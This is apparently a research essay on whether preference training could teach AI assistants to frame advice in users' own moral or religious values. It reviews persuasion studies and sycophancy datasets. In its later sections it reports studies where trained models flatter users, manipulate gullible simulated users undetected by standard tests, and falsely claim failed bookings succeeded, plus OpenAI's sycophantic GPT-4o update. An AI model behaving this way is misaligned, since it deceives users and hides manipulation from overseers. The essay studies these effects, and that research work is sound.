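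Bryan and two of the original co-authors objected that primaries get so little attention that being a voter in one matters little to people's self-image. Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, answered with a preregistered experiment on 2,219 registered voters, who took the survey online just before the 2016 presidential election. Turnout was 75.9% in the noun group and 78.5% in the verb group, a difference that could again be chance. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, had argued that researchers who repeat an experiment have enough freedom in their choices to fail to replicate a real effect. The warning is reasonable, but it applies less to an experiment whose design and analysis the researchers fixed in advance. The original estimate was most likely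 a fluke, or at least far too large. Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026), in *Big if true*, are also skeptical of the wider claim that minor cues easily sway voters.

In the telephone experiment, people who heard the noun questions gave more favorable answers about voting on seven of the ten items, even though they voted no more often. The comparison isn't clean, because the two groups answered slightly different questions. Still, if an assistant wrote "be the daughter he needs" instead of "get him the care he needs", the daughter would probably make the same decision, though she might like the sentence better.

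### When a better offer makes things worse

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested whether people weigh sacred values like other preferences, in which case a generous enough offer would at least soften their resistance to compromise. They studied 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed compromise on the issues in the experiments. The researchers separated moral absolutists, who ruled out a trade no matter how much it would benefit their people, from those who were only strongly opposed. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly four in five of the refugees.

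Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first contained only the compromise, the second added a material benefit, and the third instead added a symbolic concession by the other side. The table shows one of the two experiments run with each population.

| Who responded | Compromise | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
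| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for a century | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, without fear of Israeli attack | Israel recognizes the right of return as historically legitimate, in symbol only |

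The material benefit made non-absolutists less angry about the deal and less inclined to support violence against it, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. The benefits that provoked absolutists included promises of a peaceful life as well as money.

Symbolic concessions calmed the absolutists. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students, and of joy at news of a suicide attack among the refugees. The evidence that they reduced settlers' support for violence was weaker. Participants did not think these concessions made the deal more likely to succeed, so practical hopes probably don't explain the change. The change fits Tetlock's distinction between taboo and tragic trade-offs, because the other side was now giving up something sacred too.

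In a summary published by the Library of Social Science (2018), Atran reports that offers of this kind can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. In Baron and Leshner's interviews, by contrast, students could often think of exceptions to values they had called absolute. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod stress that the Israeli and Palestinian participants were randomly sampled from people living in the conflict, whereas earlier research relied mostly on American student volunteers. People with more at stake may well hold their values more firmly. Still, the deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured what people said they felt and would support.

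Another limit that matters for advice is that Ginges and colleagues sorted people by the values they already held and did not try to make anything sacred by describing it as sacred.

### Sacred rhetoric and compromise

Politicians often appeal to the sacred. In *The Absolutist Advantage*, Marietta (2009) analyzed American presidential debates from 1976 to 2004 and found that Republicans relied more than Democrats on sacred rhetoric, which invokes beliefs beyond dispute instead of reasoning about consequences. Marietta concludes that this often gave Republicans an advantage, but debate transcripts cannot show how the rhetoric affected listeners.

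An experiment by Marietta (2008) came closer. People who encountered moral rhetoric reasoned in more absolute terms than people who encountered pragmatic rhetoric, and held more intense views on at least two of the issues. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, object that the sample was too small and that the experiment had no control group. Without one, we can't know whether the moral rhetoric hardened people's views or the pragmatic rhetoric softened them.

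Their own three experiments, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 Americans, included a control group. The messages argued against crime-surveillance technology in the first experiment and against hiring algorithms in the other two. Moral messages said the technology harmed people, violated their freedom or treated them unfairly. Nonmoral messages said it was expensive and inefficient. The control group read a neutral description.

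Moral and nonmoral messages turned people against the technologies to a similar degree. The researchers also measured moral conviction by asking people how closely their position was connected to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. Moral messages strengthened this connection by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations. Nonmoral messages weakened it by 0.10 to 0.20, though the smallest of these drops could be due to chance.

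Only the third experiment measured compromise. Participants played a game for real money with someone who held the opposite view of hiring algorithms. Each player chose one of six policies, from full use of the algorithms to none, and they had a deal only if both chose the same one. People who had read the moral message conceded less than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They were also more supportive of a political candidate who refused to compromise, but no less supportive of one who was willing to. People who had read the practical message were no more accommodating than the control group, so avoiding moral language seems to preserve willingness to compromise without increasing it.

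These effects are small, and their explanation is uncertain. Moral messages made people feel more anger and disgust, which may have strengthened their convictions. Kodapanakkal and colleagues also asked participants how much they had thought about costs and benefits, but this did not appear to explain the effects. The results are therefore better evidence that moral language makes people less willing to compromise than that it stops them from weighing costs. The moral and nonmoral messages also gave different reasons, so these experiments, like the early reframing experiments, changed the content as well as the frame.

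An assistant's moral framing might be too slight to have even this effect. Kodapanakkal and colleagues mention an experiment by Van Zant and Moore in which moral and pragmatic frames did not differ in how much they moralized people's attitudes, and suggest that those frames were too brief. A clause about duty could have more effect if the assistant repeated the idea over weeks of conversation, but these experiments did not test that.

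### What a sacred frame could do to a personal decision

An appeal to an ordinary value gives a person one more reason to weigh against the others, while an appeal to a sacred value may suggest that weighing is itself wrong. If the assistant tells the daughter that the care home would be good for her father's comfort, she can still compare it with its cost, its distance and the alternatives. If it tells her that God commands her to move him, hiring a night carer might seem like a way to avoid her duty. She might then find it harder to reach an agreement with a brother who wants to try a carer first. She might also feel that bringing her father back would break a commandment, even if the home turned out to be a poor one.

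That could happen even though both answers recommend the same thing. The frame would have changed which options she was willing to consider, and she might not notice, just as Cohen's students didn't notice their party's influence. This would not always be bad for her. Kodapanakkal and colleagues point out that a firmer conviction is welcome if the position is right, and a woman who has made a sound decision may be better off if she doesn't reconsider it every night.

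All of this is an inference from studies of politics and conflict, in which nobody was deciding about their own family. It also combines two findings that no experiment here has tested together. Ginges and colleagues show that people who already hold something sacred react badly to material offers, and Kodapanakkal and colleagues show that moral arguments move attitudes slightly toward moral conviction. Neither shows that a sentence of advice can make an ordinary choice sacred. Such framing may also affect personal decisions less than political opinions, which people can hold with little effect on their own lives. The daughter has to get through the next night, and her exhaustion may keep her aware of the practical burden however the assistant frames the choice.

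The frame probably matters most to someone who already holds the value sacred but hasn't yet connected it with the decision. Kodapanakkal and colleagues write that people can come to see an attitude as moral by linking it to a broader moral principle, and value-congruent advice makes that kind of link. Whether a value is sacred also affects how someone responds to a practical argument. Telling a woman that a care home would save money may offend her if keeping her father at home is sacred to her, but may help persuade her if it is only a strong preference. An assistant cannot determine which is true from her churchgoing alone.

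## Do people rate AI answers higher when the answers share their values?

People differ widely in the values they like an AI answer to express, so it is plausible that they prefer answers that match their own values. In the closest test so far, however, people did not clearly prefer advice supported by reasons from their own values to the same advice supported by other reasons. Large collections of ratings show a modest preference for answers that agree with the user, but an answer can agree with users without sharing their values. This evidence is more directly relevant to the second link, raters' preferences, than the persuasion studies are, because here people chose between AI answers.

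### Whose approval counts

Developers collect feedback on answers from people in different positions. They may pay crowdworkers to play the user and compare answers. They may use votes from a public platform, where visitors ask their own questions and choose between two answers. Or they may put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in the product, so the person who needed the advice also judges it.

Paid raters may reward answers in their own moral language, but they may also guess what the user would like. If the daughter deciding about a care home mentions that she has prayed about it, a secular rater could choose the answer about God's commands because he thinks she would prefer it. Raters could plausibly make such guesses, since most people in Feinberg and Willer's follow-up could tell which argument suited their opponents' values. Training on these ratings would then teach the assistant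 what secular raters think religious users like.

If the daughter votes on a platform or presses thumbs-up, she is applying her own taste, so her approval can directly reward an answer for sharing her values. But when she presses thumbs-up, she has seen only one answer. Her click shows that she liked it, and the company would need many other clicks to work out whether she liked the faith frame, the sympathy or the practical advice. The public datasets discussed below contain only comparisons between answers, not thumbs-up clicks.

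### Agreement with the user

The best-known early evidence comes from paid raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the paired answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. A statistical model estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, other things being equal. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive, and raters also favored truthful answers.

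The user's views and the rater's values can differ in such data. In another test by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers compared an answer that corrected another person's misconception with a persuasive one that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Those who preferred the endorsement probably found it convincing, since it flattered the user rather than them.

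Agreeing with a user is often right. If the daughter says that a man with dementia shouldn't be alone at night, the assistant ought to agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, allowed for this with a grader that considers whether the user's claim deserves agreement. The grader is itself a language model, and it works in two steps:

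1. It labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, or religious or value-based. It also notes how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong response could do.
2. It places the answer's response to each claim on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). If the answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, the grader flags inappropriate agreement.

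The daughter's report that her father has walked out twice would count as unverifiable. Her statement "God wants me to look after him myself" would count as religious, and the ideal answer would respect it without endorsing or disputing it.

The grader's flags matched the majority view of three human judges for 275 of 299 answers. It flagged the other 24 for inappropriate agreement when most of the judges did not, so it somewhat overestimates sycophancy.

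The team used the grader with a new test set, SycoDrift, in separate experiments on automated judges' rubrics and on user profiles. SycoDrift contains 3,298 messages in the voices of 953 invented people. Each message is written to tempt an assistant into agreeing with something doubtful. In one, a high school student whose college application is due in three days has built the essay around an unsupported statistic. The messages vary in subject, stakes, how open the person seems to disagreement, and the kind of pressure, such as flattery, hostility or an appeal to authority. None makes a plainly valid claim, so SycoDrift measures how easily an assistant gives in, but not whether it agrees when it should.

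### What raters preferred

To study human preferences, Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to conversations from three datasets. They say the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena is an open platform where users vote, usually between answers from two different models. For Community Alignment, paid annotators in five countries chose among four answers to requests that were either supplied or their own. After dropping conversations in which the user made no claim, the team had 18,060 comparisons from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 32,891 from Community Alignment.

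The main measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, these shares were 35.5% and 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The table shows this overall gap and the gaps for some kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
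| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters had a modest preference for the more agreeable answer. Excluding ties, they chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and a little over 52% in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the results weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery because raters like it. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and many of the positive gaps appear where agreement is the right response. Where users needed correcting, the direction of the gap varied by dataset. Inappropriate agreement was only slightly more common in preferred answers, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They warn, however, that a model trained on many valid claims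 might still learn that agreement in general is rewarded.

Moral claims in Chatbot Arena fit this argument badly. Voters there favored the more agreeable answer more strongly when a user's moral claim was wrong (+23.4) than when a factual claim was right (+14.2). The paid raters of HH-RLHF favored it less strongly in the first case (+3.4) than in the second (+14.5). From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

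People may want agreement most when their own conduct is in question, and judge with more detachment when they are only playing the user. That would support the idea that the rater's position matters. But the datasets also differ in other ways. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who seem closed to disagreement, and the preference for agreement is generally stronger in conversations with such users. Some of the gaps for particular kinds of claim may also be based on little more than 100 comparisons.

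The result that comes closest to testing sacred values is from Community Alignment's American annotators. When the user made a religious or value-based claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, the gap was −0.7 points, so annotators showed no preference for the more agreeable answer. But this result comes from only 138 comparisons, based on about 46 choices among four answers each, and a real preference of ten points in either direction could easily have produced it.

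The grader is another source of uncertainty. Two other language models, used as graders, also found positive overall gaps in every dataset. But any two of the three graders agreed on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or that neither was, only 54% to 61% of the time. Random grading errors would tend to make a real preference look smaller, so the true gaps may be larger.

More importantly, none of these figures measures moral framing. The grader scores how far an answer goes along with the user's claims, so the four care home answers, which differ only in their moral frame, would all score about the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not extend to questions of advice or values that have no reference answer, and the daughter's question is one of these.

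### Answers that express different values

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, then built Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between AI answers. The two answers were equally agreeable in about 70% of comparisons, so something other than agreeableness must have decided those choices. Values are a reasonable candidate, because the researchers wanted the answers to reflect different values.

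Each participant in the survey saw 20 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose one of four short answers to each. Most sets of answers varied along one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from physical and economic security to individual self-expression. Two of the answers represented opposite ends of the scale, the third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama, Meta's language model.

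In every country, people's choices centered on the balanced answers but varied widely in all directions. Differences between countries explained little of this variation, so an assistant that guessed a user's preferences from her nationality would often be wrong, much as campaigns go wrong when they guess voters' moral values from their party.

The survey shows that people disagree about which values an answer should express. It is weaker evidence that people prefer answers that share their own values, because it grouped them by the answers they chose. Someone who keeps choosing religious answers is probably religious, but the survey would need a separate measure of her faith to confirm it. Zhang and colleagues also note that participants judged answers to requests that weren't their own, and might have judged answers to their own requests by different criteria.

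Ordinary preference data can easily miss people's preference for answers that share their values. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time. If the model offers only secular answers, nobody can choose a religious one, and the data will contain no sign that anyone wanted it.

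This seems to be normal. In English, all 21 models the team tested gave almost exclusively secular and self-expressive answers, which only 41% of participants preferred. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

The difference affected what models could learn. The team used GPT-4o to simulate a rater who always chose the answer closer to one particular value. Fine-tuning on ordinary sets of answers barely moved models toward that value, but models fine-tuned on diverse sets gave answers that beat the original model's about 70% to 90% of the time. So if most existing preference data showed no sign that raters reward religious or traditional framing, that would be poor evidence that they don't.

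Community Alignment used the more diverse method for over 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people, who often explained their choices in writing. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 raters discussed value-laden topics and received no guidelines on what makes a good answer. In principle, a researcher could use it to check whether religious raters favor religious answers. But Zhang and colleagues found that PRISM's answers, though they came from 21 models, were too similar in their values for standard training methods to learn such preferences from them.

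Researchers who tailor answers to people's values don't always ask those people what they think of the answers. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used a language model to score whether answers matched real people's survey responses, on the grounds that users' own ratings would also reflect other qualities of the answers. This is a sensible way to measure the match, but it doesn't show whether users like the matched answers.

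### The same advice for different reasons

No known study has asked people to rate AI answers that differ only in the sacred value they invoke. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each a choice between two values. In one, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party (caring for others) and preparing for a work presentation (achievement).

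Three AI advisors answered each dilemma. For a participant who put caring above achievement, their advice was:

- go to the party, because being there shows the friend that you care (own value, and the decision that value favors);
- go to the party, because it shows competence and strengthens your reputation (same decision, other value);
- stay home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself (own value, opposite decision).

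Participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. The first two advisors recommend the same thing, so comparing them tests the effect of value-matching. Participants chose the one who reasoned from their own value 31% of the time and the other 29% of the time. The unrounded difference was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.7 to 7.2. So raters may not care about the match at all, or they may care about it roughly as much as the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF cared about any single feature.

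Several things could have hidden a preference. Many participants barely ranked one value above the other. For about a third, the competing values differed by an average of roughly a point or less on a six-point scale. These were also ordinary personal values, and nobody tested whether participants would refuse to trade them. On the other hand, each reply argued from its value throughout, so participants had more to react to than a single clause about duty. The advisors' reasons differed in substance as well as in moral language, which makes it more surprising that no preference appeared.

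Participants most often chose the advisor who used their own value to recommend the opposite decision (40% of choices). This resembles moral reframing, as when a daughter who thinks duty rules out a care home gets the filial-duty answer. Park and colleagues suggest that people may seek advice partly to consider alternatives, and may welcome an alternative that starts from what they care about.

The result could have other explanations. The researchers inferred which decision each person's values favored and did not ask what that person would do, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" advice. Also, no advisor in the study recommended the opposite decision by appealing to the other value. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether participants liked the familiar value or just the less obvious recommendation. If they liked the value, preference training could reward assistants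 for disagreeing with users in the users' own moral terms, and a test for sycophancy would not detect it.

Participants later considered giving the three advisors new tasks, such as drafting a reply to a friend who had asked for advice, and could decline all three. Those who ranked one value far above the other declined more often. The third of participants with the strongest priorities chose to write the reply themselves 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. This result is exploratory and concerns drafting for someone else. But if people with sacred values are similarly reluctant to involve an AI system in moral matters, they may be underrepresented among those whose approval is used to train it.

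## How could training on approval teach value-matched framing?

Training on approval makes an assistant more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. If answers framed in a user's own values score even slightly higher than others, training should make them more common, as long as the model already gives such answers sometimes and has some sign of what the user values. Experiments with simulated users, and one with real people, have shown agreement and flattery becoming more common in this way, but no known experiment has measured how training changes moral framing. Nearly all the evidence on the third link, whether training passes raters' preferences on to the assistant and amplifies them, comes from related behaviors.

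### How optimization changes the mix of answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a behavior more common. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model.) They start from an idealized version of the optimization step. The model starts with some probability of giving each possible answer to a question, and the reward model scores each answer. Optimization then finds new probabilities that raise the average score without moving too far from the old ones. The larger a number called β is, the further the probabilities may move for the same gain in score.

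This problem has an exact solution. For a given question, let p(y) be the probability of answer y before optimization and r(y) its score. The probability afterwards is

q(y) = p(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z

where e is about 2.718 and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a weight that grows with its score. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds against that answer go up 2.7 times at β = 1 and 7.4 times at β = 2.

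Now pick any behavior and let g(y) measure how much of it answer y contains. The main theorem gives the change in its average level:

average g after − average g before = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the answers the model gave before optimization. It is positive if answers with more of the behavior tend to have larger weights. So optimization increases a behavior exactly when that behavior goes together with high reward among those answers. Raters don't have to like the behavior itself. For example, a clause about family duty makes an answer longer and perhaps warmer, and it could spread because raters like long, warm answers.

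For a behavior that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes simpler. If a share s of the answers had it before,

change in share = s(1 − s) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight of answers with the behavior and m₀ the average weight of those without it. The sign of m₁ − m₀ decides whether the behavior spreads. The factor s(1 − s) is zero if the model always or never behaves that way, and then nothing changes, because optimization can only choose among answers the model might give. Shapira and colleagues use this to explain why a model that is sure of a fact should be safe from learning to agree with users who get it wrong. By the same logic, rewarding religious language does nothing to a model that never uses any.

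### From false beliefs to moral frames

Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to one behavior, agreement with a user's false belief. The theorem doesn't depend on which behavior g represents, so g can also represent "uses the user's own value". What follows applies their theorem but is not one of their results.

Suppose the woman deciding about a care home has mentioned family duty, and 20% of the model's answers to her appeal to it. Suppose those answers score 0.5 higher than the rest, and nothing else affects the scores. Reward models usually follow the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that raters prefer one answer to another is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. With a difference of 0.5, raters would prefer a duty-framed answer to one without that framing 62% of the time. The table shows what optimization would do in this case and in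 three variations.

| Share of matched answers before | Score advantage (win rate) | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 (62%) | 29% | 65% |
| 20% | 0.07 (52%) | 21% | 25% |
| 1% | 0.5 (62%) | 1.6% | 7% |
| 0% | 0.5 (62%) | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, a preference that raters might not notice in themselves makes an occasional frame the usual one. The 52% row is closer to the evidence. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the advisor who reasoned from a participant's own value had a win rate of about 52% against the one who gave the same advice for another reason. But across that result's confidence interval, the share at β = 4 could range from 13% to 40%.

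The lower rows may describe religious users. In Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that 21 models gave almost exclusively secular answers in English. If optimization starts from such answers, there would be few religiously framed answers to reward, even with a clear preference for them, at least until a company trained on more varied answers.

A company can also use a reward model without training the assistant on it. In this method, called best-of-N, the assistant writes N answers and the company keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a parallel result for best-of-N. If the answers are otherwise equal, a slightly higher score for a frame is enough to select an answer with that frame whenever there is one. In the example, best-of-4 would select a duty-framed answer 59% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the four has that frame.

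### Where the difference in scores comes from

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in scores back to raters' choices. Only comparisons between an answer with the behavior and one without it matter. Across these pairs, they average the log-odds that raters prefer the answer with the behavior, ln(P / (1 − P)). If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, the behavior earns a higher average score exactly when this average is positive. When optimization is weak, the sign of this average therefore also determines whether the behavior becomes more common.

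Averaging log-odds gives strong dislikes a lot of influence. Suppose nine out of ten faith-framed answers are tactful and beat a plain answer 58% of the time, while the tenth is so presumptuous that it wins only 2% of the time. Faith-framed answers then win 52% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.10), so very light optimization would make them a little rarer. Stronger optimization almost eliminates the presumptuous answers and keeps the tactful ones, so faith framing rises from 20% of answers to about 24% at β = 1. If some believers resent hearing the commandments from a chatbot, training might teach the assistant to bring up faith more gracefully instead of less often.

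Shapira and colleagues describe a bias toward whatever stance the user has signaled. This bias can appear in questions from both sides of a dispute, so a reward model can learn that agreement is good even from a balanced dataset. Value-matched framing would need the same kind of bias, favoring appeals to faith when the user is a believer and appeals to liberty when the user is a libertarian. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because they then reward answers that share their beliefs. Nobody seems to have tested this conjecture, but it supports the idea that thumbs-up ratings are more likely than paid raters' choices to reward a matching frame.

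Reward models also have their own leanings, which could work against matching by pushing every user's advice in the same moral direction. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) looked at how reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Meta's Llama leaned toward words about authority, and those built on Google's Gemma leaned toward words about sanctity.

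Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement by adding a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the theory predicts, increasing N in best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. A model that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor, though *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that later training mostly changes how firmly models hold their answers.

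### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of what a model can learn from thumbs-up ratings. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, talk with users played by another language model. They trained it on the conversations that these users rated especially high or low, then repeated the process with the updated model.

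In one of the four settings, users asked about politically charged topics in ways that revealed their opinions, and all of them rewarded agreement. The model agreed with users fairly often at first, and it learned to agree strongly even with extreme views. To do that, it had to infer a user's politics from the wording of a question. An assistant would need to make the same inference to pick a matching moral frame.

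In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as drug use. Only 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful wishes, and the background descriptions of those users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on it. The model learned to encourage these users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Cues other than gullibility worked too. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A user's religion could be just as good a cue. If believers reward advice framed in terms of faith, and their messages show that they are believers, this kind of training could teach a model to give them such advice without changing how it talks to anyone else.

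The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. When users wanted to book tickets, this stopped the model from falsely telling them that failed bookings had gone through, but the model learned to talk them out of booking instead. Such a filter would probably not remove value-matched advice, because a kind sentence about honoring one's father doesn't look harmful.

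These results all come from simulated users whose tastes the researchers chose, and the researchers describe some of those tastes as unrealistic. They also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who will judge its answers. It can therefore learn what annotators like on average but can't adapt to each of them.

### When the model cannot see what users want

A later experiment shows how much the cue matters. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to be empathetic, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from none to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

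When the model could not see what users wanted, it became more lenient with everyone. For every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training, it told people at fault that they weren't in the wrong 3 to 4 points more often. Without validation-seekers, training did not change this rate. Asking for honesty hardly helped. In runs where about a quarter or half of the users sought validation, the rate rose by an average of 11 points for people at fault who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and 13 points for those who made no request.

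The result was different when the researchers stated each user's wish during training. When users wanted validation, the model learned to endorse them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It became stricter with the other users than it had been originally.

For moral frames, this suggests that training on approval can teach two habits. If users' messages or profiles show what they value, the assistant can learn to match each user. If they don't, training should push it toward whatever frame pleases the average user, which it would then apply to everyone. Most advice conversations probably fall between these cases. The daughter who mentions praying gives the assistant a clear cue, but a believer who asks only about the cost of care homes would get the frame that is popular overall, because nothing in the question reveals their faith.

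In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had small models write campaign statements for political candidates, then trained them on the statements that most of a panel of 20 simulated voters preferred. With one training method, a Qwen model's statements beat those of the untrained version in 52.4% of contests. The share of statements with populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% to 30.0%, and the share with disinformation rose from 5.7% to 7.0%. One trained model wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution", which appeals to something many Americans hold sacred. All the voters judged the same statements, so the models could learn what most voters preferred but not how to address each voter in their own terms.

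### Training on the approval of real people

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used real users instead of simulated ones. They trained two versions of a small Llama model on ratings people gave in 2023 for the PRISM dataset. One version learned from everyone's ratings pooled together. The other also learned a short numerical code for each person so it could adapt to them. Two years after the ratings were collected, 530 of the same people talked with both versions and the original model, without knowing which was which. Some conversations were about things that mattered to them, such as religion or family.

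On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original and the personalized version 5.8 points above it. Both kinds of training also made the model more sycophantic, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale scored by another language model, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.6 points. Participants liked both traits, and when length and other traits were equal, an answer one point more sycophantic received about 2.3 more points of approval. The theorem predicts this result for a trait that raters reward, and these participants had no reason to play a role.

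Adapting to each person improved on pooled training by only about 1.5 points, but this is weak evidence against value-matching. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that the PRISM answers were too similar in their values to teach a model which values people prefer. Kirk and colleagues also didn't measure moral framing, so it could have changed without appearing in their results.

### When an AI system does the grading

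Companies increasingly have a language model, instead of people, grade answers against written criteria. Criteria that sound harmless can still bring a preference for agreement back into training. To show this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues took about 3,600 values that AI systems had expressed in real conversations and chose 20, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, because they were likely to make an automated judge favor sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

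For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B on a rubric that emphasized the value and another on a rubric that favored its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of SycoDrift's messages, compared with 36.93% for the copies trained on the opposites. The gap had grown steadily from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 points. It was widest for supportiveness, at nearly 6 points.

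Part of that gap arises because the opposite rubrics made models less agreeable. A neutral rubric led to inappropriate agreement on 37.89% of messages, so emphasizing the values added only about 2 percentage points. The result also depends on which values are chosen. When the researchers drew 20 values at random, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as proof that this can happen, not as an estimate of how much it happens in deployed systems.

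A rubric could reward value-matched framing more directly. If it includes a reasonable instruction such as "Respect the user's values", a judge could easily take that as a reason to prefer an answer that mentions God when the user has mentioned prayer. The assistant could then learn the habit even if no believer had ever approved of it. A company could find this cause by reading the rubric, but it couldn't find raters' unstated preferences that way.

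### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of training on user approval going wrong in a product. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday, complaints and warning signs had led it to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for making the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

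OpenAI said in its longer account that the thumbs-up signal and the update's other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial on their own. It said thumbs-down ratings are often useful because they usually mean something went wrong, but that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen stored user information make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

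The episode fits the theory well, since users who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement, and agreement increased when OpenAI gave their ratings more weight. But it wasn't an experiment, because OpenAI made several changes at once and did not publish a comparison with a version that lacked the thumbs-up signal. Its accounts also don't mention moral or religious framing, so they are evidence only about how sycophancy spreads.

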